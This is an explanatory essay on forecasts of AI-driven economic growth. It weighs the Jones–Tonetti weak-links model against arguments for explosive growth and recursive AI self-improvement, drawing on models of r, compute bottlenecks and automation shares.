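No statistical agency records what share of the economy's tasks machines perform, so Jones and Tonetti estimated it using ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches for sources and writes reports. For each industry, the tool listed 100 to 150 essential tasks that a person could in principle do, then estimated how far machines had taken over each task at intervals of about ten years. Jones and Tonetti averaged these estimates, counting every task equally, and call the result a "heroic measurement".

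By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In a typical year, machines took over 1.7% of the tasks people still did. At that rate, the number of tasks people do would halve in about forty years. Jones and Tonetti also infer that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs.

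They then estimate that at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity after 1950 would have disappeared if machines had kept improving but had never taken on a new task. When machines only get better at the tasks they already do, the remaining weak links soon limit growth. Past growth came mostly from machines steadily taking on new tasks.

The 87% falls to 57% if σ is 0.1, so that finding holds up under a large change in σ. It is much more sensitive to errors by ChatGPT. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the 3.6-point advantage of machines over people shrinks to 0.1 points, which leaves almost no support for the historical account. Jones and Tonetti plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times. Their January 2026 slides, *Past Automation and Future AI*, mention Google's Gemini as a second source, but two language models trained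 on much of the same text may make the same mistakes.

The data also stop too early to show much about modern AI. The series end between 2017 and 2023, and ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022. Coey (2026) objects in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that the past three to five years brought important new information, which a model fitted to more than forty years of history can't reflect. Some of the numbers the model treats as fixed may also change. For example, AI could help scientists find and combine earlier work, or choose better experiments, so the same research spending yields more ideas.

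### What the simulations show

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. A fixed share of output pays for research, which produces ideas. Ideas improve machines much more than people, so machines take over more tasks, output rises and research gets more money. But new ideas become harder to find as the stock of old ones grows, and weak links limit what each round of automation adds.

They run the model with two sets of numbers. The first matches the history of all private business, so AI continues the pattern of earlier automation. In the second, the entire economy follows the history of the computer industry, where machines improved much faster. Jones calls this case "Moore's Law everywhere", after the repeated doubling of the number of transistors on a chip over decades.

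In the simulations from Jones's May talk, if AI continues the old pattern, income per person grows 2.3% in 2040, 2.6% in 2060 and 3.0% in 2080. (The March draft's summary gives 2.5% by 2075.) Growth accelerates for decades, but so slowly that few people would notice.

If Moore's Law applies everywhere, growth reaches 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040. Income is 3.2 times what steady 2% growth would have produced by 2040, and 23.5 times by 2050. Growth would have to average more than 20% a year during the 2040s, passing the 30% threshold for explosive growth before 2050. In the March draft, where growth was slower and only neared 10% by 2040, incomes became infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always needed people. The faster May path implies an earlier date. No real economy can have infinite income, so the date marks only when the equations stop describing anything possible.

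Those dates are probably too early even if the model is otherwise right. The simulation begins in 2020 with growth already at 4.7%, because it treats the whole economy like the computer industry from the first year. Actual growth was much lower. If growth doesn't break from its past trend until the late 2020s, those dates come most of a decade later.

Growth in the very long run depends on how far the last few tasks are automated. Jones and Tonetti model three cases: people always have to do 3% of tasks, machines eventually do them all, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. With the private-business numbers, the three paths look the same for 75 years. After that, full automation leads to explosive growth. If people always have to do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which the model assumes people get better at their work. Jones and Tonetti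 chose that 0.5% largely by introspection. Coey points out that people and AI often work on a task together, which could make people improve faster at the tasks that limit growth.

### How far to trust the numbers

The March draft carries a warning that its numbers may change, and they have changed with each version. The table shows how far income rises above its old trend if AI continues the historical pattern. The latest version's σ of 0.2 comes from Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026).

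| Version | σ | 2040 | 2060 | 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 0.5 | 4% | 19% | 55% |
| March 2026 | 0.3 | 3% | 13% | 35% |
| May 2026 | 0.2 | 4% | 15% | 38% |

The forecasts for 2040 and 2060 barely changed between drafts, even though σ fell by more than half. Jones and Tonetti refitted the model to the same history each time, so a change in one parameter largely offset a change in another. The near-term results are therefore fairly robust if the future resembles the past. Their published robustness checks cover the estimates of past automation but not these simulations, so comparing the drafts is the best available test.

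The long-run results are far more fragile. They depend on a number called Φ, which measures the strength of the feedback loop. When Φ is below 1, each round of growth produces a smaller one after it, and the economy settles at a steady rate:

long-run growth = Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ)

When Φ is above 1, growth explodes. In January, Φ for private business was 1.40, which is above that threshold. In March it was 0.95, which implies steady growth of 19% a year if the population grows 1% a year. If Φ were 0.90, the same formula would give 9%. For the computer industry, Φ is about 2. Forecasters shouldn't put much weight on any statement about the next century that depends on whether Φ is slightly above or slightly below 1.

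Coey also objects to the model's loop, in which a single stock of ideas improves every task according to a fixed pattern. In reality, companies would aim their research at the tasks holding them back, because improving those brings the highest returns. Jones agrees that the returns to improving weak links are high. But companies had the same incentive throughout the period that Jones and Tonetti studied, so the measured rate of automation already reflects it. Targeted research would become much faster than before only if AI made researchers much better at solving the hard cases.

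Coey also suggests counting AI systems as digital workers, whose numbers would grow with investment rather than with the human population. This would remove the model's main constraint, slow labour growth, but only in tasks that digital workers can do. A billion of them could transform software engineering and still leave a shortage of electricians. The model also has no separate category for ideas about AI, so it cannot show AI research speeding itself up. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek have built a model of this process, while Benjamin Jones argues that research has bottlenecks of its own. Coey concedes that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to build.

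### Whether people remain the weak link

The sharpest disagreement is over physical work. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people will probably still perform for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at whichever of those tasks economic growth depends on. He expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest case.

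McCluskey accepts most of the model. He thinks its low σ accounts for nearly all of the slow growth, but σ stops mattering in this way once the weak links no longer involve human labour. His forecast therefore depends on robots. He expects general-purpose robots to match a typical person around the end of this decade, while he reads Jones's slow case as putting them in the 2040s or later. He thinks robot software already learns about as well as people do and mainly needs more computing power and data, and that the remaining work is ordinary hardware engineering.

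McCluskey is right about how the model works. Jones and Tonetti's equations also produce an explosion when machines can do everything, and Jones himself says that growth could explode, but slowly. The claim about robots is much less secure. McCluskey supports it with METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and argues that the trend will carry over to physical work. But METR measures software tasks, where a failed attempt does almost no harm and can be repeated, while a robot that drops a patient can't undo the injury by trying again. Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after several finished a desert race organised by the US military research agency DARPA in 2005. Driving is also a narrower job than general labour. On the other hand, better AI may speed up the development of other robots, and the slow spread of self-driving cars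 doesn't mean that every other task will take twenty years.

Even if McCluskey is right about robots, other weak links would remain. He expects energy to be one, and Conversable Economist adds land and natural resources, which AI cannot create. Jones and Tonetti's model includes neither land nor natural resources, so the explosive growth at the end of its scenarios may be too fast, even if the model overestimates how much human bottlenecks slow growth.

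### Large effects without fast growth

Even if AI raised growth slowly, it could still rank above electricity on Silver's scale, because a transformation that takes thirty years instead of five can be just as large. Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

Some of AI's effects might also not show up in GDP. Conversable Economist suggests that AI-assisted research could give people now alive several more decades of healthy life, which could matter more to them than any rise in output. This is a possibility rather than a forecast, because medical research has its own slow steps.

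Weak links may also make harm arrive sooner than benefits. Raising output requires improving nearly every link in the chain, but breaking a single one can cause great damage. Jones's example is an AI with superhuman programming skill that helps an attacker hack into the financial system or a virology laboratory. Such an AI could have an enormous impact before most of the economy's tasks are automated.

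## The case for explosive growth from AI that only matches people

The arguments for slow growth depend heavily on there being work that only people can do. Standard growth models predict that world output could rise by 30% a year or more if AI and robots could do nearly every job about as well as an ordinary worker, but no better. This is because an economy can build machine workers far faster than it can raise and train human ones.

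### Labour that investment can increase

Economies produce things with labour and capital (machines, buildings and tools). A country can increase its capital by investing part of its output, but it can't expand its workforce this way, because that depends on births and migration. Adding capital without adding workers brings smaller and smaller gains. A bakery with ten bakers, for example, gets little from its fiftieth oven. In ordinary growth models, output per person therefore keeps rising only if technology keeps making workers more productive.

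AI that can replace workers would make labour accumulable, economists' term for an input that investment can increase. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu treat this as the main difference between AI and earlier inventions such as electricity, which still needed people to work with them.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, survey the models that economists use for this question. In the simplest one, machines replace people perfectly:

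output = A × machines + B × people

Here A is the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. If owners reinvest a share s of output and a share d of the machines wears out each year, then once machines produce nearly everything, their number grows at this rate:

growth = s × A − d

### A worked example

Suppose a machine worker costs $60,000 and produces $60,000 of output a year, so A is 1. Owners reinvest 30% of the output, and 10% of the machines wear out each year. A million machines produce $60 billion, of which $18 billion buys 300,000 new machines. After 100,000 old ones wear out, 1.2 million remain. Even without new inventions, the stock grows 20% a year, doubles in just under four years and is 38 times larger after twenty.

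In this example, income from the machines can pay for their expansion, but real machines may need outside money at first. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) defines "breakaway" as the point where savings from the income of machines and other capital are enough on their own to finance further automation. Before that point, some of the money comes from workers' savings, so automation can reduce its own funding if it cuts wages too quickly.

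The example's weakest assumption is that each machine keeps earning $60,000. A machine that does a person's job competes with that person, so adding many machines can lower both wages and the machines' own earnings. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) derives this result for AI that replaces labour perfectly. Owners can counter this effect by also building the vehicles, tools and premises that keep machine workers productive, but that uses part of the investment.

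Erdil and Besiroglu include this other capital in a second model. With no technological progress and negligible wear, they find that growth exceeds 30% a year if:

cost of a machine worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

They estimated that computing hardware as powerful as a human brain cost about $15,000. At that price, reinvesting 20% of output would be enough. With the $60,000 machine and 30% of output reinvested, their model gives growth of about 17% a year before wear and 7% after it. For growth to reach 30% after wear, the machine would have to cost about $18,000.

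Growth of 7% would still be far above today's rate in rich countries, but whether growth becomes explosive depends on the price of machine workers, which nobody knows. The $15,000 estimate leaves out robot bodies, and the industrial robots that Erdil and Besiroglu cite cost around $100,000 each. The estimate also assumes that AI software can use hardware as efficiently as the brain does. If the brain's computing power is ten times greater than they assumed, which is within the range of published estimates, the cost rises to $150,000. But they also cite evidence that the price of computing power halves about every two and a half years, which would undo a tenfold increase in about eight years.

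### What machine researchers add

Some of the machines could do research. Any discovery that makes machines cheaper or more productive raises A, and therefore growth. In the worked example, A has to rise by only a third for growth to reach 30%, which would take ten years if productivity improved by 3% a year.

More researchers could bring explosive growth sooner, although new ideas become harder to find. An estimate by Bloom and colleagues for the American economy implies that each doubling of research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25%. The table applies this figure to the worked example, assuming that a fixed share of the machines does research and that the gains arrive without delay.

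| Number of machines | Yearly output per machine | Yearly growth in machines | Years to next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $60,000 | 20% | 3.8 |
| 2 million | $75,000 | 28% | 2.9 |
| 4 million | $94,000 | 37% | 2.2 |
| 8 million | $117,000 | 49% | 1.8 |

Each doubling of the machines multiplies output by two and a half, so the next doubling comes sooner. Economists call this increasing returns. Growth can accelerate even if some inputs, such as land, are hard to expand. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that it still does if doubling the machines and other capital, with technology unchanged, raises output by just over 60%. If fixed inputs held the gain below that, the acceleration would stop.

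Trammell and Korinek distinguish between automating production and automating research. Automating production alone raises growth sharply in nearly all the models they survey, because machines can then build more machines. Growth may not rise sharply if only research is automated and production still needs people. Better technology then raises output, which helps fund more research, but with Bloom's estimate each round of gains is smaller than the last. As a result, long-run productivity growth rises only from a third to a half of the population growth rate.

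A temporary surge could still be large. Trammell and Korinek estimate that, with software as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could support about ten million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity is still growing quickly. If those virtual researchers worked out how to automate production, the surge would lead to lasting fast growth. Returns to research on chips and AI software may also be much higher than Bloom's average for the whole economy.

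Automated production also matters more than research in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. American growth reaches 15% a year, half the explosive threshold, even though people still do most work and robotics doesn't advance rapidly. Faster research adds less than 1% to labour productivity by 2030. The paper doesn't assign the scenario a probability, and it leaves out some of the ways research could speed up automation.

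Other models also produce fast growth from reinvestment. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), growth continues if the AI industry uses its own output to make more AI; otherwise it stagnates. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), collecting data and building capital produce limited growth separately but unlimited growth together. In simulations reported in Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux*, growth becomes explosive around the point of full automation even with cautious investors, too little incentive for research and workers who can't change tasks.

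This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all these models assume that machines can take over the work that limits growth. They show what follows from that assumption, but not whether it is true. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* calls the earlier reports useful thought experiments with limited methods, which is fair. No economy has ever been able to accumulate labour the way it accumulates capital, so nobody can test the models under those conditions.

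### How Erdil and Besiroglu weigh the objections

Erdil and Besiroglu offer three arguments for explosive growth. One is based on increasing returns and another on the rapid multiplication of machine workers. The third, which they consider the least robust, is that automating most tasks within a few years could cause a huge one-off rise in output, even if some tasks still needed people.

They then give nine objections verbal ratings for how likely each is to block explosive growth. The table converts these ratings into probabilities using the scale they define.

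| Objection | Chance that it blocks explosive growth | Main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation holds AI back | 10–33% | Limits would have to last for decades almost everywhere |
| Land, energy or another input runs short | 10–33% | Land and energy use could grow a hundredfold first |
| Automation takes many decades | 10–33% | It should take 40 years at most, and the last tasks bring the largest gains |
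| AI is too hard to align | 10–33% | People would probably have to keep only a limited share of tasks |
| Statistics miss the growth | 10–33% | Past errors have not consistently understated growth |
| Research becomes too hard | 1–10% | More machine workers raise output even without new ideas |
| People insist on human-made goods | 1–10% | This covers too little of the economy |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | 1–10% | None of them could replace labour in general |
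| Physics limits production | 1–10% | The economy is still far from those limits |

Alignment means getting AI systems to reliably do what people intend. If companies can't trust an AI, they will keep people in charge of important decisions, which has the same economic effect as if the AI couldn't do those tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore analyse alignment and the demand for human-made goods with similar mathematics. Suppose people keep a quarter of all tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one third. If displaced workers move into the remaining human tasks, automating everything else raises output eightfold.

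In discussing human-made goods, they say an eightfold gain could still produce explosive growth, but in discussing alignment, they say such numbers could plausibly prevent it. The difference depends on timing, because an eightfold rise averages 30% a year over eight years but only 11% over twenty. They also think an elasticity of 0.7 is more realistic, much higher than the 0.2 in Jones and Tonetti's latest model of weak links. If people keep 10% of tasks, output rises about 2,000-fold with an elasticity of 0.7 and 18-fold with 0.2.

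Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth by 2100 is "about as likely as not" if AI can do nearly all the work people do. On their scale that means 33–66%, and they call anything below 20% unreasonably low. If the nine objections they consider were independent, and each had the middle probability of its range, the chance that none of them blocked explosive growth would be only about 24%. They argue that the true chance is higher because the objections are linked, so if one fails, others are more likely to fail too. For example, if large numbers of AI workers prove very good at solving problems, they could get around several bottlenecks at once. The argument is reasonable, but nobody has measured how strong these links are, so the estimate of roughly even odds rests on judgment.

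The probability is also conditional on widespread automation. The introduction to their review, like Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, instead gives roughly even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen this century. The conditional and joint probabilities can't both be exactly 50% unless automation is certain. Forecasters should multiply the conditional probability by their own probability that AI will be able to replace workers broadly.

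Other estimates differ widely. Erdil and Besiroglu report that Tom Davidson put the probability at about 30%, also conditional on sufficiently advanced AI, in Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021). In a recorded 2025 conversation with Erdil, Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, said he was 70–80% sure that cheap AI as good as people at everything would bring growth above 30%.

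### Fast growth without an intelligence explosion

In 2025 Erdil and Besiroglu told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that they doubted there would be an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, but that they expected explosive economic growth. Besiroglu compared talk of an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, finance and cities.

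Both their views come from a belief in bottlenecks. AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and a million automated researchers sharing today's chips might soon run short of computing power for experiments. Besiroglu pointed out that progress in AI software sped up when computing power began to grow faster, and that many important innovations were ways to use more chips effectively. Patel replied that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with less computing power. Erdil answered that either good ideas or computing power can be the scarce input. Besiroglu admitted that the data are poor, because companies rarely increase one input greatly while holding the other fixed.

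A growing machine economy avoids this problem by expanding all its inputs together. More machine workers build more chips, power stations and laboratories, and their work produces more data. China grew by 10% a year largely by accumulating capital and adopting technology, though its workforce grew much more slowly. AI could expand labour as well as capital.

Besiroglu roughly calculated that the economy could double in about a year. An Nvidia H100 chip cost about $30,000 and had roughly the computing power that some estimates give for the brain. If it ran software as efficient as the brain's, it could earn a human wage of $50,000 to $100,000 a year and pay for itself within months. With the worked example's 30% reinvestment and 10% wear, the doubling time would be one to two years. But this calculation leaves out robots, buildings, falling wages and the higher chip prices that such demand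 would cause, so it is closer to an upper limit on speed than a forecast. It also applies only after AI can replace workers, and Erdil did not then expect AI to do every remote job until about 2045.

Erdil and Barnett similarly expect most of AI's economic value to come from ordinary work. Societies spend a small part of their income on mathematicians and biologists, and much more on people who organise, maintain, build and deliver things. On this view, a robot that could assemble flat-pack furniture (Barnett's suggested test) would be better evidence of coming growth than an AI that proved famous theorems.

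### Demand, resources and politics

Patel asked who would consume the output of an economy a hundred times larger. Besiroglu replied that average world income was about $10,000 a year, while some people spend millions and still want more. New products would also create new wants. Some economists object that a haircut or a restaurant meal can't become a hundred times better. Erdil answered that this objection concerns the level of output, not its growth rate. Growth of 2% a year would also raise output a hundredfold in about 230 years, and few economists consider that impossible.

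These replies show that people would want the output, but not that they could pay for it. In most of Trammell and Korinek's scenarios, workers' share of income falls towards zero, and nearly all the gains go to the owners of machines. The owners' purchases of new machines also count as demand, so growth need not depend on workers' spending. A sudden loss of wages could still cause a slump, which Korinek and colleagues leave out of their scenarios. Governments could prevent a slump by taxing the owners and paying everyone else, so weak demand is more likely to delay explosive growth than to rule it out.

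Land and energy limit growth, but the limit is distant. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching Earth, and that built-up land could expand nearly a hundredfold. Even without efficiency gains, a hundredfold expansion would allow more than seventeen years of 30% growth. Trammell and Korinek add that natural resources receive less than 5% of income today. If that share stayed at 5%, full automation would still raise long-run growth more than tenfold. If resources became scarce, their share would rise, and growth would eventually slow to the pace at which people and machines learned to use them more efficiently.

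An unforeseen bottleneck is a more serious worry. Erdil and Besiroglu note that growth accelerated about thirtyfold after early farming before population growth became the constraint. From that single case, they estimate a 40% chance that something new would block the next tenfold acceleration. They lower this figure because none of the candidates they examined seems likely to block it, but they can't examine a constraint that nobody has thought of.

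Erdil told Patel that regulation was the strongest objection. Countries have kept human cloning from developing, and Erdil thought it was reasonable to put the chance that global rules would prevent explosive growth at 10–20%. The argument against expecting this is that AI would have far more commercial and military value than cloning. England tried to keep its industrial technology at home from the 1780s to the 1840s by banning machinery exports and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers defeated the bans and Parliament eventually repealed them.

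Rules in only some countries would not hold world growth down for long. If half the world economy restricted AI and grew 3% a year while the other half grew 40%, the faster half would soon make up most of the world economy, and world growth would pass 30% within about four years. Political limits would therefore have to cover nearly every large economy to prevent explosive growth, though they could slow it much more easily. If planning rules and safety checks held world growth to 15% a year, it would stay below the 30% threshold, but output would still double every five years.

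## The case that AI would go far beyond people and reach the top level

The argument for explosive growth needs AI only to match people. In September 2024 Mowshowitz argued that AI would not stop there, and that almost any large further advance would carry it to level 10. His argument has five steps:

1. The models of 2024 had already secured about level 8, because people would go on finding uses for them even if nothing much better came.
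2. AI advances substantially beyond the generation after those models.
3. Such an advance has an impact of at least level 9.
4. An AI with that impact is either superintelligent already or able to help build a superintelligence.
5. Superintelligence is level 10, even if people stay in control of it, because creating something smarter than humans changes more than agriculture or fire did.

Mowshowitz accepts that progress might stall before the second step. After that step, he sees no natural stopping place and says it would take "some miracle of physics" for AI to stay at level 9. He therefore expects AI to end up either near level 8 or at level 10.

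### Which steps are in doubt

The first step is now the least controversial. In Mowshowitz's 2024 Twitter poll, only 45% of respondents agreed that models one generation beyond GPT-4 would eventually matter as much as the internet, but today's models are well past that generation. The second step has largely happened too, since a model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis is a substantial advance in any ordinary sense of the term.

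The third step moves from capability to impact, and economists who expect weak links to hold back growth would reject it. Mowshowitz uses the term "Intelligence Denialism" for the view that something much smarter than people would change little. He points out that an AI without a body could pay people to act for it. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI can't affect the physical world at all, but it doesn't answer Jones and Tonetti, because hired people still work at human speed. The best models are only weeks or months old, so events can't settle the matter yet.

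The fourth step would separate AI from earlier level 9 technologies. The printing press spread knowledge widely but couldn't design better presses. Designing AI is cognitive work, so a capable enough AI could do it. Still, a level 9 AI need not be good at research. AI that handled most office work, teaching and medical diagnosis as well as a competent professional might matter as much as printing did, while its developers still relied on a few thousand human researchers for each improvement. Superintelligence might then come decades later or not at all. For level 10 to follow soon after level 9, as Mowshowitz expects, AI has to speed up its own development.

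The last step depends on how far thinking can improve beyond the human level and how fast a superintelligence could change the physical world. The answers don't affect whether somebody could build one.

### How AI could speed up its own development

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people in every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that progress could instead slow down, even with AI doing all AI research, if each improvement were enough harder to find than the last.

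Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a loop in which better AI enlarges the research workforce, and the larger workforce then produces better AI. The workforce grows because each new system can do more of the work and do it faster. They expect the loop to run fastest through software, meaning algorithms, training data and code, because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, while better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

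The AI workforce could be enormous. OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of tests, AI agents used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's capacity would equal a workforce of 20 million researchers, while the leading AI companies employ only thousands. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. The calculation assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's models, and that OpenAI would use all this capacity for research.

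### Why the outcome depends on r

Researchers use r for the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is how much AI work a given amount of computing power yields. Cumulative research effort is all the research done so far, so 200 people working for a year add twice as much to it as 100 people do.

Suppose that AI does all the research and computing power stays fixed, so doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. Suppose also that the first doubling of cumulative research effort takes 12 months. The next doubling takes twice as much work. If r is 1.2, efficiency grows 2.3-fold during the first doubling, so 2.3 times as many researchers share twice the work and finish in 10.4 months. If r is 0.7, efficiency grows only 1.6-fold, and the work takes 14.8 months. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times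 as long as the one before.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 | r = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 (months) | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Round 2 | 14.8 | 12 | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| Round 3 | 18.2 | 12 | 9.1 | 3.4 |
| Round 4 | 22.4 | 12 | 7.9 | 1.8 |
| Round 5 | 27.6 | 12 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Total time (months) | 95 | 60 | 46 | 25 |
| Total gain in efficiency | 11-fold | 32-fold | 64-fold | 720-fold |

The world's population once doubled faster and faster. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) reports that it took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million at the start of the first century, and that the next doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people found more ways to grow food, which supported still more people.

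When r is above 1, the rounds shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into a finite time. In the example, that time is about 26 months if r is 1.9 and nearly eight years if r is 1.2. The equations then give infinite efficiency, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally. As software approaches physical limits, r must fall below 1 and progress must slow. An intelligence explosion would be the period before that slowdown, and it could still cover an enormous range of ability.

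### What the estimates of r show

Nobody has observed AI doing all of its own research, so estimates of r come from the history of human research. Chan and colleagues rely on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied three fields of AI and found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. The highest estimate, for language models, has a 90% range of 1.1 to 3.2. The ranges for the other two fields are 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, so both include values at which progress would fade. An earlier study of computer chess put r at about 0.8.

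Using averages of Ho and Whitfill's figures, Chan and colleagues calculate that full automation would make AI progress ten times faster within about a year and a half. They start from an estimate that software improvements now double training efficiency every 4.5 months. In their calculation, each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

Their figures also imply that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of discovery. Economists usually assume that it less than doubles the pace, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If the pace were proportional to the number of researchers, the tenfold speed-up would take about two years with the same r, and about three years with an r of 1.2. The result is therefore fairly robust as long as r is above 1 and nothing else holds research back.

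The estimates of r could be wrong in either direction. Companies increased their computing power very quickly during the years studied, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from larger computers, in which case r is lower than it looks. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r. Ho and Whitfill also had to measure research effort by counting the people who published papers, although much of the important work happens inside companies that publish little.

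Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance that software alone would sustain accelerating progress at about 50%, assuming that AI has taken over the work and that people don't deliberately slow it down. They give higher odds to two slower feedback loops: about 65% for AI that designs better chips and 80% for AI and robots that build more chips. With all three together, the chance rises to about 90%. They describe these numbers as rough, but the order makes sense because chips and factories could still drive progress if software research ran into diminishing returns, although only as fast as they could be built.

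### A model that includes the rest of the economy

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these loops in one model. In its technological loop, progress in one field of research helps the others. Better AI software can do more research on chips, for example, and better chips can run more AI researchers. In its economic loop, AI raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more research and computing power. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

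Neither loop has to be strong enough alone. Cunningham and colleagues write a version of the condition for AI as a sum:

research loop + loop through training and data + loop through experiments and AI researchers > 1

The first term represents AI improving its own software. The other two represent AI earning money that pays for the inputs named. For example, strengths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 would add up to 1.1 and produce an explosion, though none would do so alone.

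In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain summary of their model, Davidson and colleagues report that automating 8% of tasks in every sector, including research, is enough to double long-run growth, and automating 13% is enough to make it explosive. Automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in ordinary production. In a simulation fitted to recent trends in AI, automating all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years.

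These results depend most on how easily tasks replace one another. Davidson and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution at 1, which means that more AI work can always make up for a shortage of human work. Jones and Tonetti's latest value is 0.2, which makes the remaining human tasks a severe limit. The historical record also suggests that the 13% threshold is too low. By Jones and Tonetti's measure, machines have taken over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks in a typical year since 1950, which adds up to 13% every eight years, and growth stayed near 2%. The comparison isn't exact, because the model assumes that research is automated to the same degree, and past machines automated little research. Even so, ordinary automation passes the threshold too often for it to be a reliable warning of an explosion.

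The six-year run also begins at an unknown date, when AI already does all software research. Davidson and colleagues present the run as an illustration that leaves out bottlenecks. They think bottlenecks matter, but find that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti largely agree, and growth explodes in their own simulations when automation follows the pace of the computer industry. The two teams disagree mainly about how fast automation is likely to be.

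### Whether computing power and time would hold research back

Erdil and Besiroglu doubted an intelligence explosion because they expected AI researchers to run short of computing power for experiments. This is a serious objection. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Chan and colleagues accept that, on the limited data available, software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments had to grow in step with the largest training runs. More efficient software wouldn't solve this by itself, because it reduces the computing power needed for experiments and for the training runs they have to imitate by the same proportion.

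Chan and colleagues reply that researchers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, and that AI might learn to do this better. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues that makes this reply less convincing. The study accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefits depend on the scale of training contributed a factor of 2,700, and all the others together contributed a factor of only 2.6. If future discoveries follow the same pattern, small experiments will miss many of the important ones, and progress on a fixed stock of chips will soon stall.

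Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation, that researchers may have looked for methods that suit large computers because their computers kept getting larger. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have had a reason to look for different methods. Nobody has tested this. The supply of chips is still growing quickly, so a shortage would be more likely to slow an explosion than to end all progress.

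Waiting time is a further limit. The fifth round in the table above takes one month if r is 1.9, but a large training run can take three months or more. Ord shows that progress can approach a singularity only if the time needed to build each new generation of AI shrinks towards zero. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also identifies the length of the development cycle as a limit once research becomes very fast. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that extra researchers help less when some work has to happen in sequence.

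Developers can avoid part of the delay by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained. Even if they couldn't, a fixed delay between generations would rule out a singularity but not very fast progress. If each generation took three months and three successive generations brought twofold, fourfold and eightfold improvements, AI would improve 64-fold in nine months. Mowshowitz's argument depends on roughly that kind of progress, not on a singularity.

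### Cheaper AI and better AI

The simplest models treat many weak researchers as equal to a few strong ones. Tadepalli finds this implausible because no number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If r measures only efficiency, it shows how many AI researchers a company can run but not whether they can do the hardest parts of the job.

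Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is research output per unit of computing power on tasks AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the laboratory's progress. Improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks without adding researchers to the workforce.

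To estimate the growth of capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and attributes a little under half of that growth to software. On the assumption that AI research consists of short and long tasks in the same mix as METR's tests, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that people still do. Both kinds of progress then have a return that has to exceed 1, as r does:

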